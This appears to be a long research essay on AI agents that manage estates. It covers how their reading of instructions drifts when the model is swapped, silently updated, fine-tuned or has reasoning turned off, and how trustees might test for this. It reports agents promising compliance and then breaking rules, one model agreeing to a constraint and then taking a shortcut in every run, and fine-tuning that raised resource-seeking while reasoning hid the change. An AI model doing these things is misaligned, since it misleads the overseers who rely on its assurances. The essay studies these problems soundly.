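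Morris and Brubaker suggest that a ghost might one day arbitrate disputes over what a will means. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *"AI Afterlife" as Digital Legacy*, treat consistent identity as a design aim for agents that represent the dead. But if the ghost's model were replaced, the new one could keep the grandmother's jokes and turns of phrase while reversing her position on private courses. Her grandchildren might well accept the reversal more readily because it sounded like her.

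### Kafka's notes and Brod's refusal

Hu and Long also see a danger in an executor that cannot disobey. Their example is Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused and published them, which is why we have *The Trial*. A faithful agent, they write, "would have lit the fire". On this view, the judgment of trustees and courts, and Brod's disobedience, acted as a safety valve by adapting dead people's instructions to the circumstances of the living.

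Cohen (2015), in *The Betrayed(?) Wills of Kafka and Brod*, sets out Brod's reasons for not burning Kafka's papers. Brod had told Kafka in conversation that he would not burn them, and argued that Kafka should have appointed someone else if he truly wanted them burned. Kafka had left two conflicting notes, one sparing six works and the other sparing nothing. Brod believed that both came from a period of severe self-criticism, and that Kafka had grown happier in the last year of his life. He added that the quality of the unpublished work would have been reason enough to keep it.

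The conversation, the conflicting notes and the change of mood all bear on what Kafka meant. An AI agent managing the estate could consider them if someone had put them in its files, though the notes don't mention the conversation. The quality of the work is a different kind of reason, because it would justify publishing even if Kafka had meant every word. An agent that accepts such reasons has gone beyond interpreting its mandate.

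Kafka's lover, Dora Diamant, did burn some of his papers when he asked. *Kafka's Last Wish, Brod's First Betrayal*, Literary Hub's extract from Benjamin Balint's book on the case, quotes her recalling that she did this in front of him while he lay ill. Because he was present, he could have stopped her if she had misunderstood.

Brod's case is a weak precedent for overriding a signed will. Kafka's notes were informal and undated, and he never sent them. Cohen thinks they imposed a moral duty, not a legal one, and Kafka's family had authorised the publication.

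The objection to Brod is that people write wills so that an executor who disagrees cannot override them. The novelist Milan Kundera, whom Cohen discusses, complained that Brod had created "the model for disobedience to dead friends". The law professor Lior Strahilevitz argues more generally for honouring instructions to destroy property. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, he says that the right to destroy protects privacy and encourages candour and creative risks, and that courts which refuse to allow destruction may discourage people from making valuable things. Cohen's account of Kafka gives this some support. She suggests that the order to burn everything let him go on writing with a clear conscience, which would mean the instruction helped him while he was alive. Cohen herself judges Brod more kindly, because she thinks Kafka knowingly chose a friend who was likely to ignore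 the order.

Kundera admits that he too would have published the unfinished novels, but he would have said openly that he was breaking a moral rule. Brod at least partly did this, since he knew what the notes asked and explained his refusal in print. If interpretive drift leads a replacement model to take "burn my papers" to mean "keep them private", the papers survive, but nobody has decided to disobey or has to defend the decision. A later model may read the same words literally.

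A single model that reads an instruction like Kafka's literally is enough to destroy the papers. The calculation in the first section allowed a later model to return to the original reading, but no later model can restore burnt paper. If each successive model has a 5% chance of reading the instruction literally and acting on it, the papers survive ten models with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and twenty models with probability 36%. A principal who wants someone to be able to refuse the instruction, as Brod did, therefore has to provide for that, for example by requiring a year's delay and the consent of a named person before the agent destroys anything. The same rule should cover publication, because nobody can make a diary private again once people have read it. Kundera objected partly because Brod, by publishing the diaries, exposed a man who had guarded his privacy closely.

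## An experiment that replaced the model and kept the instructions

Knowing how much a replacement usually changes would help a trustee before a new model takes over the grandmother's estate agent. Kang and colleagues measured this for office assistants. They gave three models identical files and the same workplace dilemmas, then compared their choices. They knew of no earlier study that had kept an agent's files fixed, replaced its model and checked whether its conduct stayed the same.

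The experiment changed only the model, M in the paper's notation A = (M, Σ, P). It used three models whose weights anyone can download: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They come from different developers, so the experiment resembles an operator deliberately swapping models more than a provider silently updating one.

### How the test worked

The files Σ consisted of a persona and a short memory. The persona described a compliance-aware assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions when the assistant had resisted pressure, such as refusing a manager who wanted to skip a verification step. No model had produced these memories through its own work. This matters because *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that a new model tends to pick up habits from records that an old one wrote.

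Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains in PACT, a benchmark of multiple-choice compliance problems with known right answers. Each scenario had four versions: one with no pressure, one with urgency, one with a manager's insistence, and one with an argument that the rule did not apply. The instructions either stated the rules alone or added an explicit order to comply, for a total of 96 items (12 × 4 × 2).

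Each run had three steps:

1. Before seeing the scenario, the agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. It read the scenario and chose an option.
3. A follow-up message challenged the choice, and the agent answered again.

A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the commitment stated in each answer from 1 to 5 and checked whether the chosen option was on the list of compliant ones. The main results concern the choice after the challenge. An AI agent managing an estate would be in roughly the same position just after a grandchild replied angrily to its refusal.

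The researchers tested every model under four conditions. The first, the baseline, used the persona and memory. The second, the reload, repeated the baseline in a fresh session to measure replication variance. The third removed the persona and memory but kept the workplace rules. In the fourth, the researchers told the agent in an added paragraph that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift.

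The researchers ran each item five times for each model in each condition, which made 480 runs per combination and 5,760 in total (3 × 4 × 96 × 5). The judge could not classify the final choice in 80 runs, 60 of them from GLM, and the researchers left all 80 out of the compliance rates.

### Two swaps out of three changed the agent's conduct

At baseline, Gemma still complied after the challenge in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%.

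| What changed | Models | Difference in compliance (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reload) | GLM | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| | Gemma | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| The model | GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| | Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| | GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |
| Persona and memory added | GLM | −0.2 | −2.9 to 2.3 |
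| | Gemma | 5.8 | 3.3 to 8.7 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.2 | −2.1 to 4.8 |
| "Stay true to yourself" paragraph added | GLM | 1.5 | −1.3 to 4.3 |
| | Gemma | −1.4 | −3.5 to 0.7 |
| | DeepSeek | −0.6 | −3.5 to 2.1 |

*Compliance after the challenge, from Kang and colleagues. Differences between models are shown without a sign, because a swap in the opposite direction has the opposite effect.*

Both swaps involving Gemma count as drift, because the intervals exclude zero and the differences are larger than the replication variance. The differences are small in absolute terms, about 16 runs in 480 for the larger one, but an operator who moved from Gemma to GLM would roughly double the rate of rule-breaking, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

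The evidence for the smaller difference is weak. Kang and colleagues did not correct for making three comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. A standard correction would widen the intervals by about a fifth. The interval for the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek would then include zero, and the one for GLM and Gemma would only just exclude it. The result for GLM and DeepSeek does not prove that those two are interchangeable, because its interval includes differences of up to 3.5 points.

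The clearest result is the effect of the persona and memory files, which raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no significant difference to the other two models. Without the files, Gemma complied in 91.2% of runs, less often than GLM did with them. When both models had the files, Gemma complied more often than GLM. Gemma's gain was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply, though the researchers treat that breakdown as exploratory. A letter in which the grandmother explains her values might therefore guide one model well and have almost no effect on its replacement.

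The paragraph about staying true to a documented identity did not help any model significantly. For GLM, the interval runs up to 4.3 points, so a benefit as large as the drift is still possible. But the instruction is weak because it relies on the agent noticing its own drift. A new model that has seen only a persona and three anecdotes can't compare its choice with what the old model would have done.

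### Why a successor's promise is weak evidence

Before seeing the scenarios, every model stated a strong commitment to the rules, which the judge scored 4 or 5 in every run and condition. Yet at baseline, Gemma broke the rule after the challenge in 2.9% of runs (1.1% to 5.0%), DeepSeek in 5.5% (3.1% to 8.3%) and GLM in 6.2% (3.9% to 8.9%). An operator who only asked the models about their commitment would have found no difference between them.

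A promise is informative only if a model that will keep to the old readings is more likely to make it than one that won't. Suppose the trustee thinks there is a 30% chance that the new model will depart from the old readings. If both kinds of model make the same promise every time, the chance after hearing it is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 30%,

exactly what it was before.

Other studies also found that models describe their own conduct poorly. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models how they usually behave on everyday tasks, such as whether they question the user before answering. The models' answers matched their most common behaviour on about 51% of 23 questions, compared with 33% for guessing. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used records of 80 models working as agents and found that personality scores from questionnaires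 had almost no relation to behaviour, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11.

The gap can be much wider for instructions about how to do a job. In one test in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a user told assistants to open files one at a time and not to use scripts. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten runs and took a shortcut in all ten. Shin tested older models, and the results depended heavily on the task. When the instruction was to keep an audit trail, compliance was 97%. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to about 75%, which suggests that limiting what an agent handling an estate can do may work better than relying on its assurances.

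Interpretive drift can also undermine a promise in a way that none of these experiments covers. In Kang's scenarios, a model promised to follow a rule and then broke it. An AI agent managing an estate could keep its promise and still drift, because it would judge its compliance by its new reading of "education".

Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question might distinguish the models better, although they didn't test one. The trustee could ask, for example, whether the new model would pay for a twelve-week coding course. It would be better still to give the new model past requests in a copy of the system connected to a dummy bank account, and look at the payments it orders.

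### Counting changed decisions on the education clause

Kang and colleagues compare overall compliance rates, which can hide changes that cancel out. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. Based on these published rates, swapping the models could change as few as 0.7% of outcomes, if their failures overlapped as much as possible, or as many as 11.7%, if they never failed in the same situation.

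The alternative is to compare decisions one by one. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging AI systems in use, define drift between two versions as

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)],

where g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for the same request x, such as approving it, refusing it or passing it to a person.

Suppose the trustee collects 100 requests under the education clause, some real and some invented, and puts each one to both models.

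| | New model approves | New model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model approves | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Old model refuses | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Approvals rose by 9, from 62 to 71, but 15 decisions changed: 12 refusals became approvals and 3 approvals became refusals. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the new model is a little more generous, and would miss that three grandchildren lost their funding.

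Some of the 15 changes may be noise. To estimate how many, the trustee runs the old model on the same 100 requests again, and 5 decisions differ from the first run. Swapping the model changed three times as many decisions as rerunning the old one.

The new model has its own replication variance, so the trustee should rerun it too. Suppose that, for one request, the old model approves with probability p and the new one with probability q. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the old model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of those two rerun rates from the disagreement between the models leaves

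(p − q)².

If the new model changes 9 of its own decisions on a rerun, the average noise is 7 and the estimated drift is 15 − 7 = 8 decisions in 100.

Because the difference is squared, this method is poor at detecting moderate shifts. If the old model approves the coding course 30% of the time and the new one 60%, the applicant's chances have doubled, but the excess disagreement is only 9 percentage points. The trustee would do better to run each borderline request several times on each model and compare the approval rates directly.

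The direction of the changes provides another check. Random variation within one model should turn approvals into refusals about as often as the reverse. If each of the 15 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The uneven split suggests that the new model is more likely to pay than the old one. This calculation is an exact version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) cites McNemar's test as background for tracking how individual answers change when someone revises a prompt.

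Real models do change this much on individual questions while their overall scores change little. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small models, each an older and a newer version, ten times each. The newer versions scored 1.6 and 2.8 points higher overall, but the chance of a correct answer had changed by more than noise on 21% and 28% of the questions, with gains and losses almost balancing. One of the newer models improved in three subjects and got worse in law. For the other pair, comparing a single run of each version would have missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise.

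Turning off the randomness in a model's word choice reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to repeat their verdicts on the same questions. The verdicts changed about 13% and 14% of the time at the usual setting, and 3% and 8% of the time with the randomness set to zero. Small differences in how hardware performs the calculations can also affect word choice. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is negligible for words that a model is almost certain to choose or reject, but significant for words with a probability between 20% and 80%. This could change the outcome of a borderline request, where one word separates approval from refusal.

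For now, a trustee has to run the requests on the new model to find out which decisions it will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs that a correct answer would become wrong after an update and found none that worked universally.

Some of the changes may be corrections, so Abbas and colleagues use D mainly to find requests that someone should inspect. D does not include changes that leave the outcome the same, such as when both models approve the coding course but the new one pays only half the fee. The trustee should therefore also compare amounts and conditions.

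### Whether open-ended clauses would drift more

Kang and colleagues tested one set of files on one benchmark that included no wills or trusts. Unlike the benchmark, the education clause has no explicit rules or known right answers, so two models have more room to read it differently, and several studies suggest they would.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade 600 answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer supplied, using six combinations of prompt and reasoning effort. All 60 resulting graders agreed on 429 of the answers, and fewer than 90% agreed on 47. Models with similar accuracy could make opposite kinds of mistake. Switching models changed the share of errors that were too lenient by as much as 56 percentage points. If an AI agent managing a trust became more lenient in this way, it would make about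 as many mistakes as before, but more of them would be paying the grandchildren when it should have refused.

The 47 disputed answers can't show that ambiguity causes disagreement, because the researchers identified them by the disagreement itself. Their other task gives better evidence. The models and human volunteers rated the same sentences for positive or negative feeling and for toxicity. The humans agreed less about toxicity, and the models' toxicity ratings also had larger errors and depended more on how the researchers had set up the models.

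Written rules for AI systems show a similar pattern. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) traces some disagreements between the company's models to phrases they can apply in different ways, such as "objective point of view". Models can also apply the word "education" in different ways.

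The closest parallel to the estate problem may be a study of search results. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how well a passage answered a query, then switched to newer models in the same family while keeping the grading instructions fixed. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, the newer model misgraded 2.3% of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly in the mildest update the paper highlights, and 28% in the worst. In one family, an AI reviewer attributed 14% of these new errors to reading the criteria too strictly, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 of its labels and found them sound. An AI agent managing an estate would make the same kind of mistake if it began refusing courses because they lacked one minor feature.

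Yu and colleagues also found that more detailed instructions don't reliably help. Their second set of instructions replaced the overall judgment with a list of specific questions about each passage. This cut the losses from 28% to 11.5% in the worst update, but raised them from 4.8% to 11.5% in a milder one. Replacing "education" with a checklist could therefore make some model changes safer and others riskier.

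An open-ended clause may also add noise without adding drift. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) score a rule's ambiguity by asking several readers whether it permits each of a set of cases. Their score separates each reader's own indecision from disagreement between readers. With two models as the readers, the part due to disagreement is (p − q)², the same quantity as in the education example. If both models approve the year of travel half the time, the clause is as ambiguous as it can be, yet replacing one model with the other doesn't change the applicant's chances. If one model always approves the coding course and the other always refuses it, the ambiguity comes entirely from drift between them.

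Models can also differ widely in how often they follow clear rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models under identical conditions and found that their compliance rates spanned 46 percentage points, far more than 3.3. Without an explicit instruction to resist pressure, all twelve complied 9% of the time or less when given a deadline. Kang's models complied more than 90% of the time, so the results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and models.

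The multiple-choice format could also have affected Kang's results, which matters because an agent handling an estate usually has to write its own decision. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers on 60 medical cases. On cases described in natural language, the smallest model did 17 percentage points better with free-text answers, and a larger one did 10 points worse. Two models that seem similar on multiple-choice questions might therefore differ when they write freely.

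For the education clause, the measured drift will also depend on which requests the trustee includes. Suppose 80 of the 100 test requests are for ordinary university fees, and both models decide each of these the same way every time, for the same plain reasons. If all 15 changes fall among the other 20 requests, replacing the model changes 15% of decisions overall but 75% of the difficult ones, compared with 25% of the difficult ones when the old model runs twice. The trustee should report the two groups separately, because the grandchild's coding course is among the difficult requests.

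## Updates and fine-tuning by the provider or operator

Kang and colleagues knew when they had replaced a model, but a trustee may not know when an agent's model has changed. A provider can update a model without renaming it, and can rewrite the rules it trains its models to follow when reading instructions. An operator can fine-tune the model or change a setting to save money. Any of these changes could alter the agent's answer to a grandchild who asks for a coding course, even though everyone involved would say the estate still uses the same agent.

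### Updates under an unchanged name

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, close to chance, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and became worse at following users' instructions.

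In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report that ChatGPT-5 went from mostly harmful to mostly helpful behaviour in their test between mid-August and early October 2025. Another model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and a grader scores harmful behaviour, such as flattery or endorsing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin.

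The August figures came from an existing benchmark rather than the team's own runs, so a difference in procedure could have contributed to the change. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers used a name for ChatGPT-5 that ends in "latest", and OpenAI can point such a name at a newer version at any time. An operating agreement that refers to whatever version is current likewise allows the model to change without an amendment.

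Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection that other software uses, as in the chat window. A family that types the education clause into a chat window therefore learns little about how the estate's AI agent would read it, because the agent reaches the model through the API with its own prompts.

A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should identify one fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) describes a case where it may not have. One model answered tasks in one of eleven prompt styles, GPT-4o judged each answer against a standard one, and winning styles became more likely in later rounds. Liu measured how far the preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another, counting anything above 0.5 as strong. Eight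 runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, but all eight runs in June gave exactly 0 with the same protocol and dated name.

Liu infers that OpenAI silently updated the model and calls this the only plausible explanation, but Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could also have changed what it served. A rerun through a different reseller on 27 June produced the strong effect again, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change to the model behind the GPT-4o name.

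The exact zeros are also odd. Each verdict should shift the preferences a little, and the runs involve random choices, so two separately trained sets of preferences should hardly ever match exactly. Missing verdicts, or ones the program couldn't read, might explain the zeros better. Liu excluded as a data artefact another GPT-4o result in the same paper, with zero preference and zero accuracy.

An estate could face the same puzzle if its agent began refusing coding courses one June. The trustee would struggle to tell whether the provider had updated the model, a reseller had substituted another, or a technical fault had occurred between the two. Ordinary faults can affect many requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors that touched up to 16% of requests.

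Buying access directly from the provider would remove one possible cause of a changed decision, and saving every raw reply would help to find a broken connection. The trustee should also put the borderline requests to the model regularly and keep the dated answers. Those answers are needed to count changed decisions, and after a silent update nobody outside the provider can run the old model to get them.

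### Fine-tuning and reasoning settings

Operators might fine-tune the model behind an agent that handles estates to teach it the firm's paperwork or a gentler way of refusing. This training may also change the model's behavior in ways nobody intended. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this in two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan fine-tuned them on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Every version received the same amount of training on the same questions, so the harmful content explains the differences between them.

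Kaplan then used thirty questions, each in six wordings, to test self-interest, meaning whether the model would decline resources, access or powers that its task didn't need. Other questions tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and whether it refused harmful requests. Kaplan asked every version each question twice to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. With thirty questions, the method could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always answered well, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent ones.

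The harm was concentrated in particular traits. In a preliminary run, training Qwen on wholly harmful advice changed the overall score across seven traits by no more than the noise, but self-interest worsened by about 18 points (12 with new questions). An operator who tracks one score for a whole mandate could likewise miss a change confined to the education clause. Self-interest also matters under Hu and Long's protocol because the agent pays for its own computing, so a model more inclined to gather resources might read a clause about reserves in its own favour.

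Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this made a great difference to what the test detected.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

*Change in Qwen's share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice. From Kaplan. The first three figures with reasoning on, and the first with reasoning off, are within the noise.*

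At 75%, the model looked unharmed with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with it off. The same weights gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning and 42% without. In a separate experiment, also at 75%, a little reasoning hid most of the shift. The drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

The model's written reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so it does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that training on answers alone may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text also appeared to hide part of the shift, which favours the first explanation, though that result is less certain.

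This means an operator trying to save money can change the agent's decisions without realizing it. Suppose the operator fine-tunes the model on a thousand past decisions by a strict trust company, without including the company's reasons. When tested with full reasoning, the agent still works through the grandmother's letters and pays for the coding course, so it passes. A year later, someone turns reasoning off to cut costs. The weights and the mandate haven't changed, but the agent may now quickly refuse to pay, as it learned to do from the trust company's decisions.

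Turning off reasoning would save only $12 a year per estate, assuming 300 requests a year, 4,000 tokens of reasoning per request, and a price of $10 per million tokens. An operator with 50,000 such estates would save $600,000 a year, but each estate would bear the risk that the agent reads its instructions differently. The operator should at least repeat the test whenever it changes the reasoning setting. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off in any case, because the results with reasoning off show what the training did.

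Training on correct medical advice alone still lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 19 percentage points in Llama and 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, though Kaplan had not planned these comparisons. Material in the prompt had less effect. When Kaplan left Qwen's weights unchanged and placed 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, Qwen with reasoning on did not behave measurably worse, although it failed to finish 55 of 790 answers. This modestly supports giving the grandmother's papers to the estate's AI agent as files instead of training the model on them.

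Kaplan did not test provider updates, larger models or the interpretation of documents. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides as much in the models an estate would probably use.

### New rules for reading instructions

A provider may also deliberately change how its models read instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's rules for its models, already required a model to look beyond literal wording to the intent behind it. If the intent was unclear, the model should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should generally assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and never pursue goals that the instructions did not state or logically require. In *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the 2026 change, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully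 controlling the effects of their actions.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people intend.

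The update to OpenAI's Model Spec may have little practical effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in both philosophy and practice. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German news article, quotes OpenAI's caution that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

Under the 2025 version, a model should follow only the edition used in its training. If that still holds, new rules take effect only in a later model, so a trustee could not test the change of rules separately from the provider's other changes. An operator who moves the agent to another company's model also changes the rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

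OpenAI also ranks instructions by their source, with its own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds the application, then those from the user. Mowshowitz found this ranking fundamentally unchanged in 2026. For an AI agent managing an estate, the operator is the developer, the grandchild typing a request is the user, and the dead grandmother has no rank.

Under the 2025 rules, quoted text and files retrieved by a tool carry no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If the operator loads the will as a document, the grandchild's message outranks it. If the operator enters the will as a user's message, the grandchild's later message can replace it, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. The operator therefore needs to put the mandate in the developer's instructions and state that messages from relatives are only requests.

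The 2025 version also required every agreed scope of action to include a shutdown timer. When the time ran out, the agent had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope, and only the original user or developer could approve changes to an existing one. After the grandmother's death, only the operator would be left to approve changes, so a rule meant to keep an agent under its user's control would let the operator decide what the agent may do next.

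Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also lowered the priority of its principle of controlling side effects, such as spending money or deleting files. The principle used to sit at the highest level, which nobody but OpenAI can override, and now a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, though he cites Opus, an Anthropic model, as saying that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. It may still matter in an estate, where the user could be an heir who wants a diary deleted.

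### What "intent" means when nobody can ask

A model that is unsure what a living user wants can ask, and the new text relies on this. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. The grandmother can no longer decide anything, so every reading that goes beyond her words depends on a prediction.

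Suppose she wrote the education clause in 2020. She told her daughter that private coding schools were a waste of money, but wrote in a letter that she wanted every grandchild to be able to earn a living. By 2033, employers treat the coding certificate much like a degree.

| What "her intent" could mean | Evidence for it | Decision on the coding course |
|---|---|---|
| What she meant by "education" in 2020 | Her remark to her daughter | Probably refuse |
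| The purpose behind the clause | Her letter | Pay |
| What she would decide if she knew the facts of 2033 | The remark, the letter and a guess about whether she would have changed her mind | Probably pay |
| What an average, reasonable grandparent would want | Nothing from her | Probably pay |

The last row is the riskiest for anyone with unusual wishes. Under the 2025 rules, explicit or implicit instructions override the default of what an average person would want, but an agent that knows little about the person has little else to use. People often write wills because they want something that others wouldn't choose. An agent that filled the gaps in Kafka's notes with the wishes of an average author would probably have kept his manuscripts, even if he wanted them destroyed.

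The 2026 text could push the decision either way. A model trained to take more account of memories and context might give the letter more weight and start paying for the course. A model trained to distrust its own predictions might refuse, or pass the request to the trustee. Either decision could be defended as faithful to her intent. The trustee therefore can't tell from the published rules which way the decision will change, and has to test the model. General rules can't settle which of the four meanings the grandmother wanted, because only she could have said.

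### Testing before an update and suspending after one

Chishti and colleagues propose that whoever deploys a model should write down what it must do, test each area of risk separately, and block an update that misses the required standard. For the grandmother's trust, the operator might require a new model to approve every ordinary university fee, never pay an unchecked account, and differ from the old model's reading in no more than two of twenty borderline cases.

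In their own small trial, they put 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models by hand, three to five times each. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required a strict data format drifted more. One function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but random variation could also explain it. They do not settle how many runs a test needs, how strict the standards should be or how to tell whether the questions cover enough.

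Different wordings of one question don't count as separate questions, because a model tends to answer them alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the grandmother's hundred sealed questions were mostly rewordings of a few situations, they might be worth only about 33 independent ones, and the error rates calculated for her drift policy would be too low.

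Blocking an update also requires an old version to fall back on. When a provider changes a model without changing its name, the new model starts making decisions before anyone tests it. Testing can then reveal a problem, but the operator can't switch to a different model unless they have another one ready or have kept the old weights.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for banks. When the underlying model changes version, the bank must suspend the agent immediately, discard the old reference data and reinstate the agent only after it passes new tests. Nobody may waive this rule for agents in the two highest of three risk tiers. A change to the agent's standing prompt also triggers new tests, and the software compares a fingerprint of the prompt with the registered one every time the agent runs.

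The suspension rule depends on the provider reporting a new version, so it would miss a silent update. To catch other changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj would compare the agent's written reasoning with a reference set of approved examples. They worry about a lending agent that keeps approving 73% of applications but starts doing so for different reasons. The judges in the Salimes case similarly agreed on a payment but disagreed about how to read the trust. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and they tested this method only in a simulation with artificial data and no language model.

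Suspension could also harm the people the trust exists to help. If the provider released four versions a year and each round of tests took three weeks, the agent would be suspended for 12 weeks a year, or 23% of the time. A university may not wait for its fees until a suspension ends. During a suspension, the trust could let ordinary software pay the next instalment for a degree the agent had already approved, and send new requests to the human trustee.

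### Who would run the tests and pay for them

Banks have staff who check their models, but family trusts usually don't, and everyone who might do the work has a drawback. The provider knows when it changes the model but may never have heard of the trust, and Chishti and colleagues point out that a provider's tests can't anticipate what each application needs. The operator has the technical skill but chooses the settings and may earn more when the agent refuses requests. The heirs have a stake in the answers. The trustee is the natural person to be responsible, especially if the trust document includes the duty to review model changes, which Palkowski describes for investments. However, the trustee will probably have to hire someone to do the checking.

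Most of the cost of testing an update is human time. Suppose each update requires asking 100 questions ten times each on both the old and new models, with reasoning on and off. That makes 4,000 runs, or $120 at an assumed three cents each. If 15 decisions change and a lawyer at $300 an hour spends half an hour on each, the review adds $2,250. Four updates a year would cost $9,480. A trust with $200,000 invested at 4% earns $8,000 a year, so the tests would cost more than its entire income. For a trust with $5 million earning the same return, they would cost just under 5% of income.

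Trusts could share some of this testing. An independent tester could run common clauses through each new model once and sell the results to thousands of trusts. The results would show, for example, if a model had become stricter about private courses in general, but not whether the new reading fits a particular family's letters from their grandmother. To keep the tester independent of the operator, the grandmother could name one in the trust document and set aside money for its fees.

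A small trust may save money by having a person, rather than the agent, decide the difficult requests. A family with five borderline requests a year could pay the same lawyer $750 to decide them, less than a tenth of the cost of checking whether each new model would decide them as the old one did.

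## Whether a new model can use the records an old one left

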